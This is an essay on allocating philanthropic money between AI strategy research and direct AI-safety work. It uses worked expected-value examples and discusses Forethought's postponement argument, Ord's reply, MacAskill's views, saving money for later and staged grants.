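A funder who isn't sure which reading is right can weight each by its probability. Suppose the next research dollar is worth 0.2 direct-work dollars if the field is saturated, 3 if it is learning and 0.3 if the key facts are missing. These values are invented, as are the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the research dollar is worth

0.4 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 3 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 1.07

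direct-work dollars, so research wins narrowly. With 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, it is worth 0.79, and direct work wins.

The learning reading accounts for 0.90 of the 1.07. The other two readings account for only 0.17, so even large errors in their values matter little. If the funder moves probability from learning to saturation, the advice reverses once the probability of learning falls below 27.5 percent, and nobody can estimate this probability to within a few percentage points. The advice also reverses if a research dollar in a learning field is worth 2.7 direct-work dollars instead of 3.

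Funders can at least check whether a dollar of strategy research is plausibly worth three dollars of direct work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff, says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A strategy researcher costs about 1 percent of that per year. A year of research would therefore be worth that much if it made one such grantmaker's choices about 3 percent better, or ten grantmakers' choices 0.3 percent better. That seems possible for a finding that changes which danger a funder prepares for, but unlikely for another essay on a familiar argument.

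The two results imply similar budgets, although one favors spending more on strategy research and the other less. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to what people already spend. A value of 1.07 implies raising the strategy budget from $16 million to about $17 million, where the next dollar is worth exactly 1. A value of 0.79 implies cutting it to about $13 million. The difference is about $4 million in a field that spends nearly $2 billion. Knowing whether the field is learning or saturated would matter far more, since the same rule gives $48 million if it is learning and about $3 million if it is saturated.

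The value of direct work, the benchmark for strategy research, is also changing. If returns to direct work are logarithmic too, an increase in its funding from $570 million to $1,850 million in a year cuts the value of the next dollar to about 0.3 of what it was, which makes strategy research look about three times better by comparison. But the need for direct work has probably grown too, which would raise the value of that dollar. Direct work may now be limited more by people than by money. One former Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in 2026 that the organisation regularly rejected or delayed proposals that looked good enough to fund, because too few staff had time to assess them.

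Money spent on direct work can also do harm. Work on a pause may backfire, and whether it helps or harms is most likely to be unclear where facts are missing or the debate is stuck. The calculation above assumes that direct work has a known, positive value under every reading, so it understates the case for research wherever the direct work could turn out to be harmful.

Doing the calculation once for the whole field also hides differences between questions. Suppose that for research on AI-enabled coups, a funder assigns probabilities of 0.2 to saturation, 0.6 to learning and 0.2 to missing facts. For another essay on whether to pause AI, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The coup research is then worth 1.9 and the essay 0.51. A funder who averaged the two would get 1.2 and fund both.

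### Which questions can wait

The timing of research matters as well as its subject. Forethought's researchers expect that AI systems will eventually do far more strategy research than people can. In their article on postponing questions, they ask strategists to prioritize what people need to know before that happens, along with work that makes AI help available sooner or improves it.

The researchers assume that small changes from AI will usually come before the corresponding large ones. If so, the people who face the large changes will be better placed to study them, because they will have AI help and be closer to the facts.

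For subjects such as aligning superintelligence, governing space or the welfare of AI systems, they want strategists to assume a question can wait unless somebody gives a reason to study it now. For example, laws for managing weaker systems need study now, while designing laws for a society shared with superintelligent agents can wait. It is also timely to ask when AI systems might first deserve moral consideration, because some habits could become hard to change, but working out exactly how a company should respond when an AI reports its feelings can be left until later.

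They make an exception for basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, so better concepts now could improve much of the research AI does later. They also recommend finding a quick first answer to most questions that can wait, in case they are wrong about the timing.

### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the argument works only if we can be sure which questions will get the extra work in time. Let p be the probability that AI does over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Work people do now would then be worth less than 1 percent of its full value with probability p and would otherwise keep all of it, so its expected value is multiplied by roughly 1 − p. That is about a half when p is 50 percent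 and about a tenth when p is 90 percent.

The best project on one kind of question is often more than twice as good as the best project on another, so a question can still be worth choosing after its value is halved. Ord therefore concluded that timing should affect the choice of question but shouldn't be used to rule questions out.

He then applied the discount to a whole budget, assuming logarithmic returns. If w is a question's importance and x is the amount spent on it, the next dollar adds w(1 − p)/x of value. The best division makes this marginal value equal for every question, so each question should receive money in proportion to w(1 − p).

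For example, suppose a funder has $16 million to divide among three equally important topics, and the chances that AI will overtake the work on them are 0, 50 and 90 percent. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 1.6, so the topics get $10 million, $5 million and $1 million. If the last topic is three times as important as the others, its weight rises to 0.3 and its share to about $2.7 million. Forethought's proposal to spend a little on topics like the last one, as insurance, would probably give them less than this.

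These shares depend on the returns curve. With a square-root curve, which fit young scientific fields in the count that Cotton-Barratt cited, the funder should divide the money in proportion to the squares of the weights. The same $16 million then splits into $12.7 million, $3.2 million and about $130,000. If the first dollars spent on a topic achieve little, $1 million on the last topic might buy nothing useful. If so, the funder should either spend more on it or spend nothing.

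Cotton-Barratt, who replied for the article, accepted the mathematics but disagreed about how to apply it. He wanted to ask what would be most useful if the AI help didn't come in time, instead of discounting the value of the work. He thought those worlds looked considerably worse, and he was unsure whether people today could influence them more or less than other worlds. If research has three times as much influence in those worlds, the last topic's weight becomes 0.3 and it again gets about $2.7 million. If research has a third as much influence there, the topic gets about $350,000.

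He also thought it was often reasonable to be more than 90 percent sure that the help would arrive. He suggested that people living before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anybody went to the Moon. The difference matters because going from 90 to 98 percent cuts the weight to a fifth. Ord replied that he could rarely get above 90 percent because the help can fail in several ways. Researchers outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems, people may need the analysis early so that an idea has time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering long before philosophy.

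Ord's reasons seem stronger after the events of November 2026. METR measured an acceleration in AI research inside one company, and had to work there for weeks to see it. Progress was fastest in coding and model development, which fits Ord's worry about uneven abilities. On 18 November Tom Davidson wrote in Forethought's newsletter that evidence for an earlier date is also evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion could bring the AI help sooner but leave less time to use it before the big decisions, so an earlier date doesn't necessarily raise p.

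Forethought's own programme is closer to Ord's discount than to a filter. Its listed research topics for 2026 include deals with AI systems and space governance, though its researchers would postpone most work on both. In October it published an article on whether the first group to reach outer space in force could lock everyone else out. The article on postponement allows some early scoping of what might happen in space, so the two articles are compatible, but a strict filter would have allowed less of this work.

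### The case for more prioritisation research

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) makes the strongest case for spending more on deciding what to work on. He thinks hardly anybody is trying to work out which new problems deserve attention, because most people are busy with current ones. He expects billions of dollars in new donations, and training programmes are producing many more researchers. He thinks the shortage is in knowledge of how to use this money and these researchers.

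He sketches the argument with a formula from the economics of growth,

V = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where V is the good a movement does, K its money, L its labour, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α sets how much money matters relative to labour. When K and L both triple, V triples, and so does the gain from a 1 percent improvement in A. With 2026 spending of about $1,850 million, using the money 1 percent better would be worth some $18 million, which is more than the $16 million that 50 strategy researchers cost. MacAskill adds that a realistic version would include diminishing returns, and he warns that he isn't an economist. If V grew only with the square root of money and labour, tripling both would make a better A worth 1.7 times as much.

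The formula shows that A matters more as money grows, but not that research is the way to raise A. Much of his essay is about people's willingness to act on what they learn, and he expects them to change their strategic picture too slowly as AI transforms the world. If he is right, helping grantmakers read existing research might be a better use of the next dollar than funding new research. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since he helps lead the group that does much of this research.

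The areas he favours couldn't absorb much money quickly. They include AI character (how AI systems should behave), the rights of AI systems and the danger of coups, and they have few organisations to join. He expects most people should follow other careers for a while and be ready to switch later.

A commenter called Nick urged caution about moving people too quickly from areas where they have built up skills to the next idea. Suppose a team needs two years to become effective on a new problem, and strategists change their advice every three years. A team that follows each change works effectively for only one year in three, so the new problem has to be more than three times as valuable as the old one to justify the move. Even good advice can therefore do harm if it changes too often. MacAskill answered that the world may change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries,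 and that the priorities people chose beforehand are unlikely to stay right throughout that period.

### Short deadlines

Short deadlines favour projects that produce results quickly, whether they are research or direct work. Suppose the chance that the decisive period begins is 30 percent in any year. A six-month project then has an 84 percent chance of finishing in time, a two-year project 49 percent and a four-year project 24 percent. To be an equally good choice, the four-year project must be about 3.5 times as valuable as the six-month one if both finish in time. Muehlhauser learned most from research projects that took one to five years, and a near deadline reduces the value of projects that long.

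Some direct work is as slow as long research projects. MacAskill estimated in 2025 that a typical member of a university effective altruism group is about 20 and needs roughly three years to start contributing to AI safety, which means 2028 at best. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Fieldbuilding and long research may therefore both produce results too late, and comparing strategy research with direct work as a whole would miss this.

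MacAskill doubts that funders should concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives soonest. If it takes longer, a movement has more time to grow and people make better-informed decisions. If it comes very soon, events will probably be chaotic and hard to steer. He and Mia Taylor returned to the point in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which Forethought published in January 2026. A funder who agrees can keep supporting some long projects that will probably finish too late, because they would be worth a lot if they finished in time.

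### Keeping money in reserve

A funder can also save the money for later. In the podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss why a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. They make a case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. The difficulty of hiring limits how fast organisations can grow today, and AI workers would remove that limit.

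Much of the benefit of that growth disappears if every donor saves. If all donors' money grows tenfold and returns to spending are logarithmic, each dollar saved becomes ten dollars, but each of those does a tenth as much good. Donors still gain by choosing better once they know more facts. In the pause example, waiting for the deciding fact raised the expected value from 20 to 60, and that gain doesn't depend on investment returns.

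MacAskill and Davidson also discuss two objections to waiting: new donors may fund the opportunities a saver was waiting for, and people's values may drift while they hold the money. A donor worried about drift can irrevocably give the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They consider the argument for waiting much weaker for small donors. MacAskill's biggest worry is that spending well at a large scale may require years of sequential real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. If so, a funder who only saves will lack the skill to use the money well, so funders should spend some of it now, partly to learn how.

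### Direct work as a source of knowledge

That is one reason to count what people learn from direct work as part of its return. MIRI learned mainly from trying to solve alignment that the problem was harder than it had hoped. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, a researcher who moved to Forethought from empirical work misses the quicker feedback from reality, and says that strategy work can feel like writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere.

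The pause example shows what a trial can be worth. Instead of commissioning a study, the funder supports a version of the pause one tenth the size, which does 10 units of good or 10 of harm and reveals whether the full version would help. The funder then pays for the remaining nine tenths only if the trial goes well. This is worth

0.6 · 100 − 0.4 · 10 = 56,

against 20 for going ahead at full scale and 60 for knowing the answer in advance. A trial that points the right way only 70 percent of the time is worth 29, almost the same as a study of that accuracy, which was worth 30. So a funder who can run small trials may not need much separate research on the same question.

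A trial works well only if somebody can undo it. If a failed trial caused half the full harm, for instance by making governments unwilling to negotiate again after a botched agreement, the plan would be worth 0.6 · 100 − 0.4 · 50 = 40. If it caused all of the harm, the plan would be worth 20, no better than going ahead at once. Irreversible steps therefore need more research beforehand than reversible ones, and a funder could set each project's research budget by how hard the project would be to reverse. Small trials can also mislead. If one company pauses, its competitors carry on, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if they all paused.

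Grantmakers already face this problem. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder, set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on proposed grants where people still disagreed about whether the good would outweigh the harm. Manifund reports that the fund asked the panel, which has no vote, to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The fund's process that year also led to delays and a backlash from some of its evaluators, so checking whether a grant would do more good than harm takes time and goodwill as well as money.

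### Staged grants

The sum depends mainly on the probability that a field is learning, so evidence about that probability is the most useful thing a funder can buy. A funder can get this evidence through a staged grant, which pays for a first stage and makes the rest of the money depend on the results.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. Spending it all on research is worth 10.7 at the first set of probabilities and 7.9 at the second, while direct work is worth 10 either way. Now suppose the funder spends $1 million on research, looks at the results, and then puts the other $9 million into whichever option looks better. Assume that the review is right 80 percent of the time, so a learning field passes it 80 percent of the time and any other field fails it 80 percent of the time. The plan is worth

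1.07 + 9 · [0.3 · (0.8 · 3 + 0.2) + 0.4 · (0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8) + 0.3 · (0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8)] ≈ 13.4

with the first set of probabilities and about 11.6 with the second. Two funders who disagree about whether to spend the whole sum on research should therefore both start with the same first stage.

The calculation leaves out diminishing returns as the research budget grows. If returns are logarithmic and the field starts at $16 million, the staged plan is worth 11.7 and 10.4 in the two cases, and still beats direct work in both. Even without diminishing returns, the more sceptical funder gains nothing from the first stage if the review is right less than about 63 percent of the time, and diminishing returns raise that threshold.

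Funders already fund direct work in stages. Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the students' side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million for starting up, $2 million to $20 million for a second stage, and $20 million to over $200 million for growth. The bulletin lists no comparable scheme for strategy research.

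Strategy research needs a different test from a training programme because it has no graduates to count. The funder should write down the decision the research is meant to inform, the current leaning, and the finding that would reverse it. For example, the funder might write, "We are deciding whether to fund a 2028 campaign for a pause. We currently lean yes because we think there is a 60 percent chance that it would help. We would decide against it if our estimate fell below 50 percent." This would also answer Serhat's question about which finding would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

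The stopping rule should depend on whether further research could still change the decision. A funder who stops because the decision hasn't changed yet will often stop too early. If a funder agrees to pay for up to 11 of the 55 percent essays, for example, the best final decision is to drop the campaign if at least seven are unfavourable. The funder can therefore stop paying once seven unfavourable or five favourable essays have come in, because the remaining essays can't change that decision. On average, the funder stops after about 8.7 essays and always makes the same decision as after all 11. A funder who stopped after two essays because the plan hadn't changed would save more money but get no value from the research.

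Muehlhauser saw the value of Saif Khan's papers only at around the eighth, so a review after the fifth would have come too early to judge the research. The first stage has to be long enough for the funder to distinguish a field where researchers are still learning from a saturated one, which may take two years for some questions. If the decision is due in one year, the funder should settle for a shorter study or decide on present evidence.

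Other events should end a grant or change its purpose:

- If the decision closes, the remaining money should go elsewhere, however interesting the question still is.
- If the missing fact arrives, the researchers should turn to interpreting it.
- If AI systems can do the same work well for a fraction of the price, the funder should pay for those and for somebody who can check them.

Tying every grant to a stated decision would also discourage the search for crucial considerations, because nobody has listed them yet and so no funder can name the decision they will change. Researchers who must name a decision will also tend to choose one that is easy to influence, or one that a friendly funder has half made already. A funder could keep a small part of the strategy budget, perhaps a tenth, for people who look for reasons why the current plans are wrong, and judge it by whether they ever find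 one. A tenth of the field's $16 million a year is $1.6 million, enough for about five researchers.
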